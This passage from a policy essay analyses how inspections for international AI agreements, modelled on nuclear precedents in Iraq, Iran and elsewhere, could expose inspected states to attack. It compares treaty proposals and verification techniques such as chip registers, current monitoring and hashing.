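Coe and Vaynman accept much of this reasoning but ask why a state would not simply allow inspections if openness brings peace. They answer that the state's rival cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns.

They also dispute Debs and Monteiro's view that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had stopped pursuing banned weapons. They point out that American search teams proved this at modest cost after the invasion. But those teams worked in an occupied country whose government had already fallen. No government would willingly grant that kind of access, so the example is better evidence that the trade-off exists than that it can be overcome.

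The two arguments are compatible. A state has to weigh the risk of being attacked on suspicion if it refuses inspectors against the risk of being attacked over what they find or record if it admits them.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, to illustrate the comparison. Suppose an agreement is worth B to a state, an attack would cost it L, and the chance of attack is p0 without inspectors and p1 with them. The state should admit inspectors if

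B + (p0 − p1) × L > 0.

If B = 5, L = 100 and p0 = 10%, the break-even value of p1 is p0 + B/L, or 15%. The last two rows of the table each change one further assumption.

| Situation | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors add a little risk: p1 = 12% | 5 + (0.10 − 0.12) × 100 = 3 | Admit |
| Inspectors double the risk: p1 = 20% | 5 + (0.10 − 0.20) × 100 = −5 | Refuse |
| Refusing also looks suspicious: p0 = 18%, p1 = 20% | 5 + (0.18 − 0.20) × 100 = 3 | Admit |
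| Inspectors' data makes an attack more damaging: p1 = 12%, loss of 130 with inspectors | 5 + 0.10 × 100 − 0.12 × 130 = −0.6 | Refuse |

The third row is a simplified version of Debs and Monteiro's argument, and the fourth is closer to Coe and Vaynman's. The size of the loss matters as much as the risk. If an attack would bring down the government, so that L is 1,000, the break-even point falls from 15% to 10.5%, and a very small added risk is enough to make it refuse inspectors.

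Inspectors may make an innocent state safer. If a clean report would deprive its enemies of an argument for attacking, p1 could be lower than p0, and the state should admit inspectors even if the agreement brings it no other benefit. But this works only if the enemies take the report into account. Iraq received favourable reports from the IAEA in December 1998 and March 2003, and was attacked both times.

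p1 is usually higher for a guilty state, because the inspectors may find what it is hiding. B is also lower, because the state would have to give up the project. The exception is a state that confesses as part of a bargain, as Libya did in 2003.

Distrust of the inspecting body raises p1 for innocent and guilty states alike, because leaked data would help an enemy to bomb either.

Guilty states have the strongest reasons to refuse, so a refusal looks like guilt. How much it should count depends on how many innocent states are also afraid. Suppose that a quarter of states are cheating and that all of the cheats refuse inspection. If one in ten innocent states refuses too, the chance that a refusing state is cheating is

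0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1) = 77%.

If half of the innocent states refuse, the probability that a refusing state is cheating drops to 40%. Refusal would therefore be much weaker evidence of cheating if many innocent states stopped cooperating. A government that still treated every refusal as an admission would be likely to attack an innocent country.

### What AI inspectors would learn

Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips in data centres, so most proposals for AI inspection begin by counting chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is one of the most detailed. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks. Their draft treaty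 would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²².

Each member state would give a new international body a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the location, type, number and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available. Member states would update it every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously, in person or with cameras and sensors, and could rerun a sample of the declared computing work to check whether the operator had described it truthfully. They would also interview researchers.

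Other plans add sources of information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using data centre suppliers' records to find hidden sites, and checking building designs, as the IAEA does, which could reveal hidden rooms. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes anonymised reports on how operators use the largest data centres, eventually backed by inspections.

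An attacker would value some of this information much more than the rest:

| What inspectors would learn | Use to an attacker | Could a rival learn it without them? |
|---|---|---|
| Location of large data centres | Needed for any strike | Mostly yes, from satellites, power use and news reports |
| Location of small or hidden clusters | Shows what would survive a first strike | Often not |
| Number and type of chips | Shows which sites matter most | Roughly, for large sites |
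| Power supply, cooling and building layout | Shows where a small strike or sabotage would do most damage | Partly; equipment outdoors is visible |
| Network connections and remote shut-off controls | Helps with a cyberattack | Only by spying |
| What the chips are computing, and when | Shows whether and when to attack | Only by spying |
| Names and jobs of leading researchers | Helps to recruit, threaten or kill them | Partly, from publications |

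Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably locate sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. If they are right, a capable rival would learn little from a register about where the biggest targets are, but much more about small clusters. These are poor targets individually but would matter if a state were keeping them in reserve. Iran's enrichment plant at Isfahan, whose exact location is still secret, is comparable.

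The row on researchers has a precedent in Israel's targeting of Iran's nuclear scientists in June 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Under their draft, governments would keep track of such people and their employment. An attacker who obtained those records could use them to find targets, and a state cannot replace experts who are killed the way it can rebuild a building.

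*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that physical inspection may be much harder if AI data centres are part of military installations, because inspectors could leak sensitive information. A state that moved its AI work onto army bases for protection would therefore make the trade-off worse, and would have good reasons to keep inspectors out even if it were innocent.

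AI inspectors would need to be present almost all the time, because a state could break the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years, or 730 days, to reach the banned amount of training. At the same speed per chip, 10,000 H100s would take

730 × 16 / 10,000 ≈ 1.2 days,

or about 28 hours. Under the draft, a state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, so it could finish a banned run before its first reply was due. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the speed of arming raises the floor on access. It could also tempt a rival to strike on early signs without waiting for a finding. The temptation should be modest at first, though, because developers had already exceeded the limit by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times the banned amount.

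### What the proposals provide for

Some plans treat inspection as a way of deciding whether to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would disable a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeded. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. States could begin by spying and secretly spoiling a rival's training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. They could then escalate to physical strikes on data centres and, in dire circumstances, wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, since cheaper kinds of sabotage should work.

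They write that the threat of attack gives states "leverage to demand transparency measures from rivals, such as inspection". Inspectors could then spare data centres from attack by showing which ones only run consumer services. Inspection would make p1 lower than p0 for the owner of an ordinary data centre, but higher than p0 for a government with a project its rivals feared.

That is reasonable if inspectors can tell the two kinds of data centre apart and rivals believe them. But the same chips can answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next, so a clean report on a data centre could be out of date in days. A country without enrichment plants, by contrast, would need years to build them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma for states, which want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones.

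Hendrycks and colleagues also advise states to agree not to bury or fortify their data centres, so that each can still disable the others'. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly concludes that its "Threat of Sabotage" scenario would be stable only if each side could both see the other's projects and sabotage them. A state that joined such a scheme would be agreeing to let its rivals watch its projects and to stay vulnerable to attack. Two evenly matched powers might accept that because each could do the same to the other, but a weaker state would not have that assurance.

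Article XII of the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would allow any member to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware, if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the rules. The target could be a member or a non-member. Except in emergencies, states would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They would also have to keep the action proportionate, explain it publicly and stop once the threat had gone, and they could not use it to overthrow a government.

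Under this draft, a violation would do far more to justify an attack than an IAEA noncompliance finding does. Article II provides that anyone who develops AI without approval and exceeds the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", and Article XII treats that aim as grounds for force. In 2003 Blair had to argue that Iraq still possessed weapons that were "unaccounted for", whereas the treaty would presume the equivalent conclusion once the limits were breached. Its drafters believe that superintelligence could kill everyone and that requiring proof of intent might delay action until it was too late, but the rule would also make a mistaken finding more dangerous to the inspected state.

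The way inspection information is shared would add to the danger for most members. The inspecting body would pass everything it received, including an inspected third country's register of chips, unfiltered to the United States and China, the two governments best able to use it for an attack. Those two states would also be the first members of the Executive Council, which reviews attacks afterwards and acts by consensus, so either could presumably block a ruling against itself.

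The drafters reply that deterrence is central to the agreement and that stating the threat of force openly makes it more effective. They have a point, because staying out would not make a state safer. Outsiders could not buy chips from members and could still be attacked, and a member that withdrew would have to hand over its large clusters or disable them. In the worked example, this raises p0, the danger of refusing. But, as Pauly argued about Iraq, a threat works only if its target believes that complying will bring relief. Under Article XII, each member would judge for itself whether the evidence against another was credible, so a member that complied could still fear attack.

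Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in June 2025 as precedents. They note that precedents show only that a measure is possible, not that it will work. But they present the bombing of Iraq as part of the response to its "nuclear noncompliance", although the IAEA had just reported that Iraq was cooperating adequately. They also don't mention that inspectors lost access for a long time after both attacks. An AI agreement that depends on continuous monitoring would be unlikely to survive a similar loss of access.

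Other researchers doubt that a treaty would need force. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The paper argues that such enforcement would probably be unnecessary, because racing to superintelligence endangers the racer too, and rational governments would hold back if they could verify that others were doing the same. This depends on governments agreeing about the danger, since a leader who thought superintelligence was safe and profitable would still want to cheat.

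The penalty in Belfield's plan is economic. An International AI Agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and under a companion agreement, countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. This would raise B, the value of joining, without raising the risk of attack. If access to chips increased B from 5 to 12 in the worked example, the state would admit inspectors even at p1 = 20%, since its net gain would be 12 − 10 = 2. The incentive would be weaker for a country that can make its own chips, and China has a growing chip industry.

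### What governments have said

The best-known official endorsement came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres. In 2023 he expressed support for an international AI organisation similar to the IAEA, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

The United States and China have taken different public positions on international bodies for AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. He objected to bureaucratic management and defended national sovereignty, and those objections would apply even if nobody had ever bombed an inspected state. Two months earlier Li Qiang, the Chinese premier, had proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, though supporting such an organisation does not amount to offering to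 admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres.

Neither position is good evidence about whether fear of attack discourages cooperation with inspectors. A government that sees no benefit in international control would refuse inspectors even if they added no risk. Fear of attack could make a difference only if the government wanted an agreement. Even then, its effect might be hard to detect, because AI companies also have commercial reasons to keep outsiders away from their software, and a government could cite those reasons without admitting that it felt vulnerable.

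### States with nuclear weapons

The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, have nuclear weapons, unlike Iraq, Syria and Iran. An airstrike on either would therefore be very unlikely, whatever inspectors reported. They would probably not use nuclear weapons over a bombed data centre, but an attacker would have to risk being wrong about that.

The superpowers accepted some dangerous disclosures during and after the Cold War. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, and that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. He concludes that, with enough preparation, the problem of revealing data centre locations should be manageable. But the superpowers could have retaliated after an attack,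 unlike most states with nuclear power plants. Baker also wrote two years before Israel and the United States bombed plants that Iran had declared to the IAEA. His comparison is therefore more reassuring for the United States and China than for smaller states.

The superpowers were wary of inspectors even though they had nuclear weapons. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and Coe and Vaynman found that American officials eventually decided they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and industrial processes. The two sides agreed on narrower inspections in 1987. American officials might similarly reconsider letting Chinese inspectors into the data centres of the leading AI companies.

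The more realistic fear between nuclear powers is sabotage. It would do less damage than bombing, but governments might resort to it far more readily. Suppose that successful sabotage would cost a state 20, and that inspectors' knowledge of its networks raised the chance of it by 30 percentage points. With B still at 5, the result is

5 − 0.30 × 20 = −1,

and the state should refuse. A government could thus be confident that nobody would bomb it and still have a sound reason to keep inspectors away from its chips.

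Bombing might also achieve less against AI than against a nuclear programme. A developer can copy a trained model to another site in advance, which is impossible with enriched uranium. Destroying a data centre would interrupt training and remove computing power, but any copies of the models stored elsewhere would survive. This gives an attacker more reason to strike before a model is finished, when the evidence is weaker.

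### States that host other countries' data centres

Iran attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf in 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing it. More than six months later, an Amazon facility in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline (Wall Street Journal, carried by MSN as *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone*, 2026). Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon could not recover data held only in one of its three groups of data centres in the United Arab Emirates. In July Iran said it had also destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

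Inspection played no part in these attacks. Iran found the buildings without help from AI inspectors and badly damaged some of them with drones. This supports the view that disclosing the location of a large commercial data centre would add little to the risk of attack, but it also shows that the risk is already considerable.

The Emirates planned a data centre complex that would draw five gigawatts of power, with OpenAI taking a fifth of the capacity. By September OpenAI had not signed a lease, and the Journal reported that the deal appeared to have stalled. Countries like the Emirates depend on imported chips, so a threat to cut off their supply, as in Belfield's plan, could push them to accept inspectors. But if most of the benefits of an AI agreement went to the countries that develop AI, a host country might value the agreement at 1 instead of 5, while any missiles would still land on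 its territory. In the worked example, the lower value would reduce its break-even point from 15% to 11%.

A clean report would also give a host limited protection. Inspectors might reassure a country that feared a secret American AI project in the Gulf, but they could not have reassured Iran, which was retaliating against the United States. If a foreign tenant broke the rules, the host could face an attack over a training run it knew nothing about.

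## Proposals to keep inspection from serving an attack

Diplomats, inspectors and researchers have suggested three ways to make inspection less dangerous for the inspected state. Governments could ban attacks on inspected sites, inspection bodies could follow stricter rules about what they conclude and whom they tell, or inspectors could use methods that reveal less. Less revealing methods keep target information from an attacker, but a government could still cite the inspectors' conclusions to justify an attack. Bans and reporting rules are meant to prevent that, but they depend on the restraint of states that are able to attack.

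### Bans on attacking inspected sites

The laws of war already protect some nuclear sites. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids attacking a nuclear power station if the attack may release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. The article does not cover enrichment plants or research reactors, and neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol.

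In 1983, two years after Israel bombed Osirak, the IAEA's General Conference called for an explicit ban on attacks against all peaceful nuclear installations, according to the texts collected in the IAEA's *Prohibition of all armed attacks against nuclear installations devoted to peaceful purposes* (1991). In 1985 it declared that any such attack, or the threat of one, violated the UN Charter, international law and the Agency's Statute. That resolution did not bind members, so the Conference also used it to urge them to adopt binding rules.

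Members never agreed on such rules. In 1986 Mexico proposed, on behalf of the Group of 77 developing countries, that government experts draft an agreement (IAEA, *Draft Resolution on the Prohibition of Armed Attacks on All Nuclear Installations*, 1986). A year later the General Conference only authorised the Agency to help the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, if asked. By August 1991 the forum had not asked, and its negotiators were still trying to reconcile the need to avoid mass destruction with a condition that a ban should not create "undue military advantages". They presumably feared that a state would use protected plants to shelter military work.

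According to IAEA records, Iran introduced a new draft resolution in 1990. Iraq had bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr during the war between the two countries. In the resolution it adopted that September, the General Conference recognised that an attack on a safeguarded facility would require the Security Council to act immediately. Four months later, the coalition fighting Iraq bombed Iraqi nuclear installations. Blix, then the Agency's Director General, mentioned the bombing to the Board in February 1991, but the Board did not discuss it.

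The response to an attack has depended heavily on who attacked and why. In 1981 the Security Council, the General Conference and the Board all condemned Israel, and the Agency suspended technical assistance to it, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Neither the Board nor the Council condemned anyone for the strikes of June 2025, and Eslami complained about this to the General Conference that September, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

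Iran had a draft resolution ready for the same meeting. *Proposed resolution by Iran several other countries at the IAEA General Conference* (2025), from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, lists Belarus, China, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela among the sponsors. They wanted the Conference to condemn the June attacks and reaffirm that all states must refrain from attacking or threatening peaceful nuclear facilities. Western diplomats told the Associated Press that the United States had lobbied hard against the draft and had raised the possibility of cutting its funding for the Agency if the Conference adopted the text and moved to curtail Israel's rights.

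Iran withdrew the draft at the last minute on 18 September and deferred it for a year. Najafi, its ambassador, said that many members had complained of "severe pressure and intimidation" from Washington (L'Orient Today's *Iran withdraws draft resolution to ban attacks on nuclear facilities*). Howard Solomon, the acting American representative, said that members would have overwhelmingly defeated the draft. Both men had reason to say so, and neither claim can be checked because no vote was held. Russia's sponsorship of the draft was also awkward, because Russia had seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station by force in 2022. In September 2026 Iran again raised the subject at the Agency, calling for a "zero-tolerance policy" on such attacks, according to Press TV's *Iran calls for ‘zero-tolerance’ policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA* (2026).

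India and Pakistan have both kept a ban for much longer. In an agreement signed on 31 December 1988, each promised not to undertake, encourage or take part in any action aimed at damaging the other's nuclear installations. The ban covers enrichment and reprocessing plants as well as reactors, and every 1 January each government gives the other the latitude and longitude of its sites (NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*). They made their 35th consecutive exchange in 2026 (News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026)), less than eight months after they fought for four days (RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026)).

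India and Pakistan each doubt that the other's list of nuclear sites is complete, and their agreement has no compliance measures. It probably lasts because both countries have nuclear weapons and similar sites to lose. It also requires no inspectors or findings, so an accusation of cheating can't remove a site's protection.

The United States and China could make a similar promise not to attack each other's data centres. The wording of the India–Pakistan ban would suit them because it covers "any action" aimed at damage. That could include sabotage, which nuclear powers have more reason to fear than bombing. But such a promise would contradict the plan of Hendrycks and colleagues, who want each power to remain able to disable the other's AI projects. A country that could not retaliate would also have less reason to trust the other's promise.

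### Whether a ban would shelter violators

The usual objection to a ban is that it could protect a state that was breaking its obligations. According to the legal note from Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA, the United States told the Board in June 2025 that nothing in the Agency's Statute prevented states from taking "legitimate steps for their own or collective self-defense". Solomon made a related argument that September, saying the threat from Iran's enrichment programme had required decisive action.

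A ban on attacking only safeguarded sites would not protect secret ones, which would give states a reason to declare them. It also need not prevent sanctions or force authorised by the Security Council. The UN Charter already forbids other attacks unless they are self-defence, so a ban would mainly stop states from citing self-defence to justify attacking the protected sites.

The objection is stronger when the Council cannot act. After Iran was referred to the Council in September 2026, the Arms Control Association thought Council action unlikely because Russia and China opposed it. A violator protected by a permanent member could therefore avoid authorised force, and a ban would remove its enemies' remaining legal argument for attacking. The violator could also accumulate uranium enriched to 60 per cent in full view of inspectors, as Iran did.

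A rule could instead protect sites from attack only while inspectors had the access they were entitled to. On 12 June 2025 it would have covered Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, since inspectors were still working there. The rule would need an exception for access lost because of an attack. Otherwise an attacker could bomb a site, wait for the inspected state to close it to inspectors, and then lawfully bomb it again. An institution would also have to decide whether access was sufficient, which would bring back the dispute over findings.

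### Rules on findings

China, Russia and Iran said jointly in September 2026 that reporting Iran to the Council risked politicising what should remain "a technical matter". The Agency's staff already leave the verdict on compliance to the Board, as Blix left it to the Security Council in 2003. But Blair then reached his own verdict, so Blix's restraint kept the inspectors neutral but did not protect Iraq. Asking inspectors for a verdict is also dangerous, as Butler's report showed in 1998, because it gives a government planning an attack a strong reason to influence them.

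Specifying the kind of breach may help more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, notes that rules could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define it as a procedural violation. The second approach would have suited the 2025 finding against Iran, which concerned unanswered questions. But if obstruction carried a lighter penalty than a substantive violation, a state that was hiding something would choose to obstruct. The penalty for obstruction would therefore have to be severe, though it could be economic rather than military.

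Inspectors can also state what their findings do not show. Blix did so in February 2003 when he gave a figure for Iraq's missing chemical weapons, but Grossi left the assessment most favourable to Iran out of his remarks before the vote in June 2025. The Board could require the Director General to include such a statement with every adverse conclusion, and could repeat it in its resolutions.

Blix's warning did not stop Blair from using the figure a month later, so the statement would have little effect on a determined government. It might matter more to undecided parliaments and allies. The accused state would quote it as an acquittal, as Iran did with Grossi's report, but that is tolerable because the statement would also correct governments that claimed the inspectors had found a weapon.

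Of these rules, an attacker can most easily ignore the one that gives the inspected state time to answer. In January 2003 ElBaradei asked the Security Council for a few more months of inspections, which he described as an investment in peace, and the invasion of Iraq began less than two months later. In June 2025 the Western sponsors of the Board's resolution offered Iran a final opportunity to answer, and Israel attacked less than a day later. The sponsors could not have made Israel wait longer, but they could have set a date for Iran's reply and said publicly that an attack before then would defeat the resolution's purpose.

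For ambiguous findings about AI, the RAND paper suggests increasingly severe steps. Inspectors could request clarification, investigate a particular question, demand more intrusive checks in one place, and then demand a temporary pause of the computing cluster or impose partial penalties. The pause is especially useful because a large cluster could finish a banned training run in little more than a day. Pausing it would give the accused state time to reply without letting it finish the run.

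For a cluster of 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a rate the RAND paper uses in another calculation, a five-day pause would cost

10,000 × 120 hours × $2 = $2.4 million.

A pause would do little harm compared with an attack based on a mistake, though rivals might make false accusations to slow each other down. Requiring the accuser to pay for a pause that turns out to be unjustified would discourage this.

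### Rules on inspectors and data

After the UNSCOM spying scandal, UNMOVIC employed its inspectors as UN staff instead of borrowing them from governments. Blix accepted intelligence from governments but did not give them UNMOVIC's information in return. These rules addressed Iraq's most justified complaint, but they could not prevent a government from secretly recruiting an inspector.

States can also exclude inspectors they distrust. Iran's safeguards agreement lets it object to individual inspectors, which gives it some protection against spies but also a way to obstruct inspections. In September 2023 Iran used this power to bar several of the Agency's most experienced inspectors. Grossi condemned the decision and said it had removed about a third of the core group assigned to Iran. A similar rule for AI would need a limit on how many inspectors a state could reject. A ban on inspectors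 from rival states could leave too few who were qualified, because few people outside the leading AI countries know how to run a large training cluster.

Restricting what inspectors may pass to governments would protect target information more directly. *Iranian Foreign Minister Says IAEA Resolution 'Disrupts' Cooperation* reports that Iran suspects the Agency was Israel's source on the scientists Israel killed, though nobody has shown this. Inspectors could give the Board amounts of nuclear material and their conclusions, but keep coordinates, building plans and staff names in Vienna. For AI, this would mean abandoning Scher and colleagues' plan to pass everything unfiltered to the United States and China.

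The main difficulty is that inspectors need governments' help. Baker writes that they rely on voluntary tips from intelligence agencies to find undeclared nuclear sites, and that the earlier system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones. An agency that supplies a tip wants to know what came of it, and governments cannot easily vote on evidence they have not seen. If a small panel read the secret file and advised the voting governments, fewer people would know the coordinates, but the panel's members would be obvious targets for spies.

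### Counting warheads under covers

American and Russian inspectors found ways to check nuclear weapons without learning much about them. Under the New START treaty of 2010, escorts accompanied inspectors at missile bases, and the host could cover a missile's warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. If the host said an object was not nuclear, inspectors could check with a radiation detector.

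Baker finds that the strongest verification systems for American and Russian missiles had no known major failures at detecting violations. They worked because the treaties limited things that inspectors could easily count or measure, and satellites could check much of the rest. He also notes that the two countries accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones, so a limited system can lead to a stronger one.

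These methods protected designs but not locations, and they did not remove the fear of attack. When President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, he complained that Western countries were asking to inspect Russian nuclear sites while helping Ukraine strike Russian bomber bases. His complaint is weak evidence of fear, because he was also retaliating for Western support of Ukraine, but it shows that even a state with thousands of nuclear warheads can cite attacks as a reason to keep inspectors out.

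### Checking AI without seeing the model

Inspectors do not need to examine a whole data centre. Suppose a banned project occupied 5% of the racks that hold the chips. If inspectors opened 60 racks at random, the chance that they would open at least one belonging to the project is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

In a hall with 2,000 racks, inspectors would see only 3% of the equipment. Tamper-evident seals and cameras could then show whether anyone had changed the hardware between visits.

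Such checks are good at finding missing or altered chips but much less useful for finding a banned training run, because a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

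Measuring the current supplied to an AI chip can reveal whether the chip is being used for training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers placed a sensing coil around a chip's power supply and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. They fitted a statistical model to the current the chip drew while idle or answering users' requests, then tested whether the model would flag training, including training disguised in five ways. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods of training. When training alternated with permitted work, it detected all 188 episodes of training, with a median delay of three seconds.

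The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if 10,000 chips each had a monitor with that rate, inspectors would receive

10,000 / 8.8 ≈ 1,136 false alarms an hour.

Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raised them together, since a large training run uses thousands of chips at once. Deliberate deception is harder to handle. If the operator secretly ran training while inspectors recorded what permitted work looked like, the monitor could later miss hidden training.

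Other methods use hashes, short codes computed from data. Changing the data changes the code, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the code. The device proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) would sit on every connection between a data centre and the outside world and pass on hashes of the traffic, not its content. The device would make it harder to smuggle out the results of a secret project but would not directly prevent the project. Someone would still have to check the building for hidden transmitters.

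Hashes can also commit a developer to a record of its training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to adapt or run a model. AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of layers, records the numbers passing between the blocks, and gives the customer hashes of those numbers. The customer can later choose part of the work to rerun in a protected area of a processor and compare the results with the record. The same procedure could help an AI verifier check a declared training run, but it would not reveal a run the developer had not declared.

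The protected area relies on confidential computing, which isolates code and data even from the machine's owner. Nvidia's H100 chip supports it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that versions on AI chips cannot yet protect work spread across several chips, and the largest training runs use hundreds or thousands. The RAND paper also predicts that attackers could hack existing versions.

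| Method | What inspectors would learn | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | What staff know, and who the staff are | Usable now; effectiveness uncertain |
| Random checks of racks, with seals | Which hardware is in the racks they open | Usable now for counting chips; tamper-proof server cases need work |
| Confidential computing | Result of an agreed test | In use on a small scale; not ready for large training runs |
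| Current monitoring | Whether a chip's current matches its declared work | Tested in experiments |
| Network taps | Hashes of traffic | Proposed design |
| Rerunning parts of a training record | Whether those parts are accurate | Research |

The methods that governments could use soonest reveal some of the most sensitive information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says low-tech methods will probably be critical if states need verification in the near future. It recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites to make close inspection less intrusive.

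Careful procedures can make even interviews less revealing. In one arrangement in the RAND paper, an employee uses a computer to check the company's statements about his or her own work, while representatives of both sides sit where they cannot see the screen. The inspectors know that someone with direct knowledge has read the statements, but they do not see the company's secrets. However, they learn the employee's identity, which an attacker could use.

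None of these techniques hides a large data centre from satellites. The RAND paper acknowledges that an adversary could use declarations of who owns AI chips to choose military targets, and suggests deterrence and physical shielding as protection. Shielding would help a state that expects to be bombed, but it conflicts with Hendrycks and colleagues' advice to leave data centres unfortified.

### A verdict without the evidence

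The RAND paper proposes a test that would give inspectors only a "pass" or "fail", computed on machines that both sides had vetted. This would protect a developer's models and code well. But a government that wanted to attack could quote a "fail" as easily as a long report, and other governments would have much less information to check its claims against. Blix's detailed statements in 2003 let anyone see where the figure of 6,500 missing bombs came from. If he had been able to announce only that Iraq had failed, Blair's interpretation would have been much harder to challenge.

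Inspectors could reduce this danger by keeping hashes of the records behind each result. An accused state could then show the original records to a neutral panel, which would use the hashes to check that nobody had altered them. The state would still have to reveal some secrets to defend itself, perhaps within days and while a rival was preparing to strike.
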